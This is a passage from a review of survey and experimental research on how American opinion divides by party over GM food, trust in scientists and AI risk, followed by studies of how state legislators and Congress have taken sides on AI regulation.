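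Suppose opposition in Vermont fell from 50 to 45 on some scale while it rose from 40 to 44 elsewhere (these numbers are invented). The estimated effect would be −5 − 4 = −9, and nearly half of it would come from the rise outside Vermont. This estimate assumes that opposition in Vermont would have risen by the same 4 points without the law. The 19% is a relative fall on the study's scale, not the share of Vermonters who changed sides.

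That assumption is the weakest part of the study. Vermont is small, rural and liberal, and its residents had argued about GM food for years before the law. They may have lost interest once campaigners had won, or grown calmer because the campaign's warnings stopped, and either would look like an effect of the labels. Only one state went through the change, so an unrelated local event could also have affected the result. The Vermont and national figures also came from separate surveys, which makes the comparison less exact than if one pollster had questioned everyone.

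Another problem probably biased the result in the opposite direction. Some national companies put the labels on their products everywhere, so shoppers in other states saw them too. If labels do reassure people, opposition would have fallen a little in the comparison group, and the study would have underestimated the effect.

The result makes sense if people resent having no choice. Gaskell had concluded in 2000 that the lack of labels was Europeans' crucial complaint, and Slovic's research found that lack of control is one of the things that make a hazard dreadful. Earlier experiments by Marco Costanigro and Lusk had also found little sign that a GM label by itself made shoppers more afraid. But support for GM food in Europe fell after the EU introduced strict labels, and most shops there removed the food, so few Europeans could get used to seeing the label. The Vermont study is good evidence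 against the prediction that labels cause alarm, but weaker evidence that they would reduce opposition everywhere.

### Doubting scientists' motives

A message about what scientists think can only persuade people who trust scientists. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a survey of 5,111 American adults from October 2025. 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans were at least fairly confident that scientists act in the public's interest, a gap of 25 points. The gap was about 6 points in April 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Republicans' confidence then fell by 22 points in under two years and has changed little since, while Democrats' has stayed close to 90%.

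Democrats and Republicans therefore split over climate change long before they split over trust in scientists. The split over trust cannot have caused the one over climate change, but it may be making that one harder to mend. Among Democrats, 56% of college graduates had a great deal of confidence in scientists, compared with 37% of those without a degree. Among Republicans the shares were 15% and 13%, so education made almost no difference, just as it made none to their views on the cause of warming.

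Polls from 2026 suggest that trust is steady or rising slightly, though their questions differed slightly. Research!America (2026), which campaigns for medical research, found in January that 83% of adults had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, up from 78% a year earlier. In February, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,650 adults for *Americans More Confident in Career Scientists at U.S. Health Agencies Than Leaders* (2026) and found that they trusted career scientists at federal health agencies significantly more than they trusted the officials in charge. They also had more confidence in professional medical and scientific associations than in the agencies. Someone who distrusts a statement from the health department may therefore be doubting the politicians who run it.

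Confidence that scientists will "act in the public's best interests" concerns their motives, and a person can lack it but still think scientists are clever and careful. Many Americans seem to hold this view. In Pew Research Center's 2024 survey, 89% of adults described research scientists as intelligent but only 65% described them as honest. In the October 2025 survey, 76% of Republicans called government investment in research worthwhile, 11 points more than trusted scientists to serve the public. People would be unlikely to want to fund scientists' work if they thought scientists were incompetent.

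Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024) reported that Democrats were also far more likely than Republicans to want scientists to play an active part in policy. A Republican who suspects that climate scientists favour big government will not find them more trustworthy on learning that 97% agree, and may take the figure as evidence of groupthink. Doubts about scientists' motives call for measures such as disclosing who paid for the research or having scientists stay out of arguments about taxes, whereas better credentials and clearer statistics would help with doubts about their competence.

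Doubts about GM food seem to work in a similar way. The German group Testbiotech, for example, complained about who did the safety research, not about their ability. In *The (im-)moral scientist?*, people who doubted that GM food was safe rated scientists as more competent than other participants did, but with only about 125 people, this could easily be chance. *A four-level model of political polarization over science*, a survey of ten European countries, found high trust in science overall, but the safety of GM food was among the claims people trusted least. Climate change divided left from right more than any other claim in the survey.

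### First experiments on opinions about AI

There are fewer experiments on AI, and the best-publicized one lacked a control group. In March 2026 the physicist Greg Kestin moderated a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the two surveyed the audience before and after. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 89 of about 180 people answered both times. The median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, if companies develop it largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to 70%.

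The median exaggerates the change because people chose from wide bands, and moving up one band could add 20 points. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The 15 who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine raising their estimate and none lowering it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, but nobody checked their expertise, and two people are too few to show a pattern.

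Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as might be expected of people who had chosen to attend. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with the same statement. Although the survey at the event was anonymous, some people may have raised their answers because they knew what the speaker hoped to hear. Kestin put counterarguments to Soares during the event, but the study cannot show how ordinary voters would react or whether the listeners still felt the same a month later.

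In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) studied a milder risk by randomly assigning 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in buildings, and two read that AI's demand for electricity could rival that of whole countries. In each pair, one text attributed the claim to a scientist and the other to a news report. The fifth group read nothing.

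| Scale from −100 to +100 | No text (average) | Change after hopeful text | Change after worrying text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI companies need stricter environmental rules | 41.7 | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |

Reading one paragraph changed what people believed about AI and the environment, but it changed their views on regulation much less. On average, even people who read the hopeful text wanted stricter rules. The worrying text also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, by 10.5 points, while the hopeful text did not make them more optimistic. Bad news may affect a wider range of beliefs than good news does, but Brodeur and colleagues point out that the hopeful text dealt only with buildings, while the worrying one dealt with AI in general.

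These effects are far larger than those of consensus messages on climate beliefs, probably because few people had thought about AI's electricity use, while many had spent years forming opinions about warming. The researchers asked their questions straight after the reading, so the effects may also have faded quickly. Attributing the information to a scientist rather than a journalist made almost no difference. Neither source was a party cue like those that have moved Republicans and Democrats apart on climate change. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, has registered an experiment on whether thinking about one's economic or cultural identity changes opinions about AI, but has not posted results.

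People increasingly get information from AI systems, so these systems could themselves bring people closer to expert opinion. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans, each of whom disagreed with most academic economists on an issue such as whether rent control works or tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some first read a warning that the chatbot had learned from sources that favoured the other party. In the strongest version of the warning, Democrats also saw a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with Donald Trump, and Republicans saw one of Altman with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

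Without a warning, people's belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning removed

(1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20 = 28%

of the effect, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. The share who abandoned their original view completely dropped from 34% to 22%. Democrats and Republicans reacted in much the same way. The warned participants did not ignore the chatbot. They wrote more and argued back, as people do when they are defending their own side.

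Everyone in the experiment talked to the chatbot, so it did not measure how much people's answers would have changed without a conversation. The researchers had chosen people who held a mistaken view, and some of them would probably have given a milder answer the second time anyway. If so, the chatbot persuaded people by less than the measured 1.20 points, and the strongest warning removed more than 28% of its real effect. With that warning, 72% of the measured change remained. DiGiuseppe and Robison also found that most people who saw no warning did not yet have strong opinions about ChatGPT's politics. Trump has called AI models "woke" and some left-wing activists are urging people to cancel their subscriptions, so people may soon already have such opinions when they talk to a chatbot.

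## American polls on AI risk, by party

In June 2025, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, according to Anderson and Bishop's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), a Pew Research Center analysis. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a report on a poll for *The Economist*. Opinion changed between the two polls, but the polls also asked about different things. In 2026 alone, pollsters measured party gaps on AI as small as 5 points and as large as 65.

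### Where the parties agree and where they divide

Most people in both parties want limits on AI. In a Fox News poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, similar shares of both parties said it was important for the government to keep AI under human control and protect workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

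Republicans and Democrats differ more on AI questions that involve issues they already disagreed about. In the Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats cared more about environmental harm, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Yet PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), about another AP-NORC poll that month, described growing concern over AI's environmental impact as shared by both parties. Both reports can be right, since a Republican may dislike a data center's effect on the local water supply but still rank the environment below jobs and China.

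The parties also differ in how much they trust institutions. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Democrats were 13 percentage points more likely than Republicans to lack confidence in the government to regulate AI, and 12 points more likely to lack confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

The gaps are widest when a question involves a politician or a politician's recent actions. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In a poll that month by YouGov (2026), 64% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans said AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Kamala Harris,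 the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight policy areas in the survey. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points.

The table below also includes the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual survey of company reputations. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Democrats now had "almost no favorable view" of AI companies, but the figures it printed are milder, with 35% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans saying their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. That question measures change in opinion, not whether people like the companies.

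| Answer | Poll | Sample | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, June 2025 (Anderson and Bishop) | 5,023 adults | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| Protecting the public interest should come before innovation | Fox News, May 2026 (Balara) | 1,002 registered voters | 83% | 77% | +6 |
| My opinion of AI has become more positive in the past year | Axios Harris, May 2026 (The Washington Times) | National sample | 35% | 44% | −9 |
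| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 adults | 65% | 53% | +12 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 adults | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| Trust the US a lot or some to regulate AI effectively | Pew, March 2025 (Anderson and Bishop) | 3,605 adults | 36% | 54% | −18 |
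| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, September 2026 (Labow) | 2,140 adults | 76% | 54% | +22 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | Economist/YouGov, September 2026 | Adults, including 1,401 registered voters | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | 77% | 53% | +24 |
| AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools | Economist/YouGov, March 2026 | Adults | 64% | 24% | +40 |
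| Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | 73% | 8% | +65 |

The last two rows are as much about the military and Trump as about AI. In all the others, Democrats gave the more worried or less trusting answer, although the difference in June 2025 was only one point. As in the climate polls, pollsters define the parties differently. Annenberg, like Pew, counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it, while YouGov and Fox News report independents separately.

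Chance can produce some of the smaller gaps, because a poll of 1,000 people contains only a few hundred from each party. AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), from a Washington group that wants tighter regulation, breaks down a June 2026 sample of 1,007 likely voters that included 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. If the Fox News poll had about the same mix, the margin of error on its 6-point gap would be

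1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 362 + 0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 339) = 0.059, or about 6 points.

So the parties may not differ at all on that question, but the gaps of 20 points or more are far too large for this to matter.

### How worried Americans are

Most Americans are worried about AI, and few trust the people building it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. It also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, and that 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed AI down.

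When Quinnipiac asked the same respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI systems acting on their own. 47% wanted companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published 12 days earlier, also found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they preferred slowing development to stopping it.

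Other pollsters got similar answers on speed. AP-NORC found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. In February the Pew Research Center had found that 63% thought AI was developing too quickly.

People also expect some good from AI. In the Annenberg survey, 57% expected it to help medical research, though only 17% thought its effect on the country over the next ten years would be positive and 42% thought it would be negative. Only 14% expected it to have a good effect on household utility costs. The survey also found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 43% of those who expected its impact to be very positive. In the 2024 comparison of experts and the public, many experts also expected AI to do good but thought it was regulated too little.

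Worry about AI is still rising on some measures but not others. According to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), the share of adults more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has barely changed since. But the share expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. A survey by Gallup and Bentley University (Gallup, 2026) found that 39% thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 but about the same as in 2023. Semafor reported from the same survey that only 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

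### Republicans used to be the more worried party

In 2021, when the Pew Research Center first asked, 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. The Republican share was about 15 points higher, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Concern rose in both parties until 2023, then kept rising among Democrats and fell among Republicans, and by 2025 the two were level. McClain and Park broke the 2026 answers down by age, not party, but other questions show Democrats becoming more concerned than Republicans.

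YouGov asked people in 2023 and again in 2026 whether they were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares liberals with conservatives instead of Democrats with Republicans. This is a rough substitute for party, since most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans.

| Answer | Earlier | Later | Change in gap |
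|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Anderson and Bishop) | 2023: D 46%, R 59% | 2025: D 51%, R 50% | −13 to +1 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI (Pew Research Center) | 2024: D 54%, R 70% | 2026: D 74%, R 61% | −16 to +13 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly (Pew Research Center) | 2024: D 59%, R 60% | 2026: D 65%, R 53% | −1 to +12 |
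| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 2023: liberals 42%, conservatives 45% | 2026: liberals 61%, conservatives 44% | −3 to +17 |

Americans have become more divided by party on only some of these questions. The partisan gap grew from almost nothing to 12 points on companies and 17 points on human extinction. The gap on general concern closed. The parties swapped places on confidence in the government and ended up slightly closer together.

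National totals can hide changes within each party. The share of all adults without confidence in AI companies was 59% in both 2024 and 2026, because Democrats lost about as much confidence as Republicans gained. Belief in human-caused warming followed a similar pattern between 2001 and 2026, though the parties moved much further.

The gap between the parties over whether AI is moving too fast may have widened during the summer of 2026. In early May, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought it was. In late September, AP-NORC found 76% and 54%. Around that time, some leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and Trump had rejected the idea because he thought China would benefit. Republican voters may have followed him. The 14-point drop among Republicans could instead come from how the pollsters find respondents, since YouGov relies on people who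 volunteer for its panel and AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling.

### Does the president's party explain the change?

Republicans were the more worried party when Joe Biden was president, and Democrats overtook them when Donald Trump was. The simplest explanation is that people trust the government with AI when their own party runs it. This fits the changes in confidence in the government very well, since Republicans' confidence rose and Democrats' fell after the 2024 election.

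The same explanation fits a comparison in Anderson and Bishop's analysis. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats. Few Americans are likely to have studied European AI law, so many respondents were probably giving their opinion of the EU or of Trump.

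Which party holds the presidency explains worry about AI itself less well. Democrats' concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president. Conservatives were about as likely to fear that AI would end humanity in 2026 as in 2023, although a Republican had since become president. If voters worried less when their own party took power, both figures should have fallen.

Many Republicans also have no firm opinion about Trump's AI policy. *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September poll of 1,007 likely voters with no named sponsor, found that 77% of Republicans approved of his job performance but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, while 42% were not sure. Asked for their own priority in AI, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats chose safety over innovation. The gap between the parties was 7 points on this question and 36 points on the president. Only 28% of Republicans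 thought Trump put safety first.

The president seems to have some influence on partisan opinion of tech companies. In the Axios Harris poll, Republicans rated OpenAI one point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Meta, Nvidia and X also became relatively more popular with Republicans. When YouGov asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Republicans largely sided with the Pentagon. But the parties' Axios Harris ratings of Anthropic differed by only one point, even though the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using it.

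Age could account for part of the shift too. McClain and Park report that between 2023 and 2026 the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55%, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Younger voters lean Democratic, so these changes by age would also affect the difference between the parties.

Jobs are a less convincing explanation. Among employed people in the Annenberg survey, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans worried about losing work to AI. Democrats are more likely to have a degree and to do the kind of office work that chatbots can do, but Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, found that college-educated voters were much less worried than others about AI taking their jobs.

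Neither party has persuaded the country that it would handle AI better. A New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September 2026 gave Republicans a small lead, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. If a poll doesn't offer "neither" as an answer, many people who would have chosen it will pick a party, and small differences in wording or sampling can then decide which party leads.

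### Who people think will win and lose

A study suggests that views of AI's economic effects already follow political lines more than overall worry about AI does. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians for *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. They asked how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, including whether it would help workers or replace them. Dolan (2026) describes the study in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*.

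They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people by patterns in their answers rather than by age, income or party. This produced four groups. At one extreme, people thought AI would make workers more productive and bring consumers cheaper, better goods. At the other, people thought companies would use AI to replace workers and save money, and that consumers would suffer too.

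These beliefs predicted which policies people wanted. Those who saw AI as a threat preferred measures to delay or prevent job losses, such as heavy regulation or bans on some systems. Optimists preferred helping workers adapt through retraining or financial support. Both sets of beliefs correlated with people's existing political preferences, and Borwein and colleagues warn that politicians could easily exploit the division.

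Two other surveys seem to contradict this. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI was "not a polarized issue", although the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Clearer Thinking, a group that studies how people reason, found in the same month that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. Its statistical model, which also included age, sex and other characteristics, explained only 8% of the variation in concern.

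Two people can be equally worried about AI and want opposite policies, so the contradiction is smaller than it looks. A trade unionist who wants the government to forbid driverless trucks and a business owner who wants it to pay for retraining may both say they are "somewhat concerned", and a pollster who asks only about concern will find that they agree. Borwein and colleagues, whose warning about politicians is a forecast, measured beliefs at one moment, so their study can't show whether people's politics shaped their views of AI or whether both came from older views about companies and markets.

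### Wording, sponsors and priorities

In the Annenberg survey, 78% of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but people's answers still change easily with how the question is asked. Quinnipiac found that 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup found that 39% thought it did more harm than good in general, but it also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of both, and 52% chose that. Similarly, YouGov measured a 9-point party gap on the pace of AI in early May 2026, but a 5-point gap when YouGov (2026) asked a similar question three weeks later.

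Questions about extinction are especially hard to interpret. In an older YouGov survey, 44% of Americans called AI at least a somewhat likely cause of human extinction, but 25% said the same of an alien invasion and 62% of an act of God. Such figures aren't comparable to an expert's estimate that the chance of extinction is 5% or 10%, because a person can be "somewhat concerned" about something they think very unlikely. Differences over time or between parties are more informative, since everyone answered the same question, but small changes in wording matter there too. In another YouGov survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, a smaller gap than the one between liberals and conservatives on AI.

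Some of the most quoted polls come from groups that want a particular result. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans said they would support a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* A question about testing AI models in the published questionnaire (AI Policy Institute, 2026) mentions "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses" before asking for an opinion, which makes caution the natural answer. But this wording probably did not create the majority, because Quinnipiac and Fox News found even larger majorities for safety standards and for putting the public interest first.

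Toscano and Stone published their survey of almost 6,200 people through the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that has campaigned against federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. About 80% of respondents wanted Congress to hold AI companies liable for harm to children, a proposal few people would oppose in the abstract. Toscano and Stone say they worded their questions neutrally, and several respondents complained that the survey was biased in favour of AI companies. Those complaints are weak evidence that the survey was balanced, but they do suggest the questions were not crudely loaded against AI.

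Their survey also included an experiment that is harder to bias. Each person read about a Democratic or Republican congressional candidate with one of three positions on AI, chosen at random, and said whether that position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters favored candidates who would make AI companies liable for harming children. Candidates who wanted to limit state regulation gained no support, and in the conservative states with larger samples, Republican voters became less likely to vote for them. Toscano and Stone advise caution about people's reports of switching votes.

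Opinion polls on an issue do not show how many people will base their vote on it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI, but those voters may still choose a candidate for other reasons. Among parents in Toscano and Stone's survey, 38% worried about what AI would do to their children's job prospects, while 51% worried about their children's health, 50% about crime and 47% about the quality of their schools. In a discussion published by The Argument, a political magazine, one pollster thought it might take a crisis to make AI a priority for voters. Another pointed out that polls had shown people opposed ending the constitutional right to abortion, but had not shown how much ending it would hurt Republicans with voters until the Supreme Court did so in 2022.

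All these polls also predate the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Candidates argued about data centers during the campaign, and only later surveys would show any effect of its last weeks or of the results.

### Other countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries the Pew Research Center surveyed in 2025, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of about a third across all the countries and about one in six South Koreans. The Canadian half of Borwein and colleagues' study shows that views of AI can follow politics even when people are not reacting to an American president. But few comparable figures by party exist outside the United States, so it is unclear whether voters elsewhere have begun to divide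 over the risk of extinction as American liberals and conservatives have.

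## How legislators, companies and campaigns are taking sides on AI

Neither party has been consistent on AI so far, which matters if voters form opinions partly by watching politicians. State legislators from both parties have passed AI laws together when the debate was about secrecy or privacy, but have divided when it turned to race. Donald Trump opposes most new limits on AI companies, yet 17 Republican governors objected in 2025 when Congress tried to stop states from setting their own limits.

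### What state legislators wanted before ChatGPT

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on legislators. The researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. Of these, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose between two statements, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans chose the one that described AI's social and ethical risks as a major concern.

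Democrats and Republicans disagreed about what governments should do. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. The other Democrats and 53% of Republicans wanted governments to monitor companies and offer incentives without formally regulating them. Another 8% of Republicans wanted to let companies regulate themselves. Support for giving the government more staff and expertise on AI was also about 31 points lower among Republicans.

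The gap also depended on what the AI was for. The legislators were most divided over weapons and policing, which the parties already argued about, and least divided over online recommendations and self-driving cars.

| Risks outweigh benefits | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | +36 |
| AI in policing | 51% | 18% | +33 |
| Automating work | 30% | 18% | +12 |
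| Online recommendations | 53% | 48% | +5 |
| Self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | −3 |

Only about 2% of the legislators replied, and those who did were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part. The sample contained about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the margin of error on the gap over formal regulation is roughly

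1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 43 + 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 84) = 0.17, or 17 points.

A 29-point gap is too large to be due to chance. But a survey this small could easily have missed a 10-point difference over whether to regulate immediately, so the parties may have agreed less on that than they seemed to.

### Four triggers of party conflict

Jacobson and colleagues also studied the hearings, debates and votes behind five state laws that regulated AI between 2019 and 2022, grouping the laws into four cases. From these cases they identified four things that can set off party conflict over a new subject.

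Whether legislators split by party over AI depends partly on how people define the problem. The parties have argued about racial discrimination for decades, so a complaint that an algorithm discriminates by race is more likely to divide them than a complaint that nobody can see how it works, which has no party history. The policy tool also matters. Legislators from both parties may accept requiring companies to tell people when they use AI, but Republicans tend to resist anything that creates paperwork for businesses or a bigger government. A third factor is who takes part. Legislators recognize the sides at once when insurers testify against civil rights groups, but they may not when the witness is a computer scientist.

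The last trigger is the existing policy area that the new issue joins. Facial recognition could come up as a policing, schools or privacy issue, and each area has its own lobbyists and voting patterns. Sponsors can present a bill as part of whichever area gives it the best chance, a tactic the study calls "subsystem shopping".

| Law | Main problem in the debate | What it required | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
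| Idaho 2019, risk scores for defendants | Secrecy, after supporters dropped racial bias | Public access to records about the tools | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, AI in job interviews | Privacy and transparency | Notice and consent | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois 2021, amendment to the 2019 law | Racial bias | Reports on applicants' race | Some Republicans against |
| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Discrimination | Self-testing and reporting by insurers | Party line |
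| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several, including bias and privacy | A pause on purchases, and interim rules | Republicans divided |

### How Idaho's bill won every vote

Some courts use algorithms to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date if released before trial. In 2019 Greg Chaney, a Republican member of Idaho's House, sponsored a bill that would have required such tools to be free of bias. Supporters told a committee that the algorithms could allow racial discrimination. Another representative denied that such bias existed. A lawyer speaking for the state's criminal defence attorneys called the bias "a theoretical potential problem" and said the real unfairness was in the existing bail system, which favours people with money.

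Chaney and his allies then changed their argument. Chaney said the main concern was that nobody could know how much weight a tool gave to each factor. The bill narrowly passed committee. Chaney agreed to amend it, and the final version dropped the requirement to show that a tool was free of bias but let the public inspect the records behind the tools, even when a company called them trade secrets. Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

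The change in argument helped the bill, and so did two organisations. The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail bonds, helped to draft and amend it. Those companies lose business when judges use risk scores to release people without bail, so Republicans heard an established industry asking for regulation. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The testimony interested some legislators who had opposed the bill.

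Supporters won unanimity by giving up part of what they had wanted. A defendant in Idaho can find out how a tool works, but the law does not require anyone to correct a biased tool.

### Two Colorado bills, a year apart

Colorado's 2021 bill required insurers to test their pricing for discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote.

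The following year's bill was stricter. It stopped police forces and public schools from acquiring more facial recognition tools while a working group wrote a policy. Six academics spoke or sent testimony, all in favour, and a representative of the state's police chiefs also wanted a pause. Only two witnesses opposed the bill, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, a company that sells facial recognition. Republicans were split, and some who had opposed the insurance bill voted for this one.

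Two bills can't show whether the academics made the difference, because the bills also differed in other ways. The insurance bill regulated private companies with experienced lobbyists, while the facial recognition bill restricted public bodies and faced hardly any organized opposition. If the academics did make the difference, that would encourage anyone who wants experts to be heard, because Republican voters' trust in scientists had already fallen sharply by then. In the 2021–22 survey, Republican and Democratic legislators also gave academics similar ratings for importance as advisers on AI's ethical effects.

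The study covers only bills that became law, so it can't show how often party conflict stopped an AI bill, or whether the same triggers were responsible. Even the bipartisan votes may exaggerate agreement, as Illinois shows. In 2019 its legislators agreed to make employers who used AI to assess video interviews tell applicants and get their consent. Republicans could accept this as a light rule that implicitly approved of AI in hiring, and Democrats as a first step towards a stronger one, a kind of agreement that Jacobson and colleagues call "pseudo-consensus". When legislators took the next step in 2021 and required some employers to report applicants' race, a small group of Republicans voted no.

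### Which states have acted since

Other research also finds that party conflict depends on what a bill does. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi describes a study of 181 state AI bills up to 2022. Democrats were more interested in passing bills to protect consumers, such as bans on hiring software that rejects applicants because of their names. Bills without such protections, many of them meant to attract investment, showed no clear party pattern.

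Denford, Dawson and colleagues analysed 385 state AI bills in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (2026). Legislators proposed the most bills in Democratic-leaning states that were also young or wealthy, including California, New York and Illinois, and fewer in Republican, older or poorer states. This pattern could reflect a party divide, or the large, rich states may simply have more staff to write bills. The number of proposals also doesn't show how legislators voted.

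Republicans have taken both sides on state AI laws. The lawyer David Stauss, quoted in Bracy (2026), *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, says that several Republican states have passed AI laws in the past two years, though Democratic states' laws went further. He adds that the Trump administration helped to kill AI bills in Utah and Florida, two states that Republicans run.

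### The Senate's 99–1 vote

The same split among Republicans had appeared in Congress in the summer of 2025. The House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from regulating AI. In the Senate's version, states that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI projects. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* that state attorneys general and legislators from both parties opposed the provision, as did the 17 Republican governors. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

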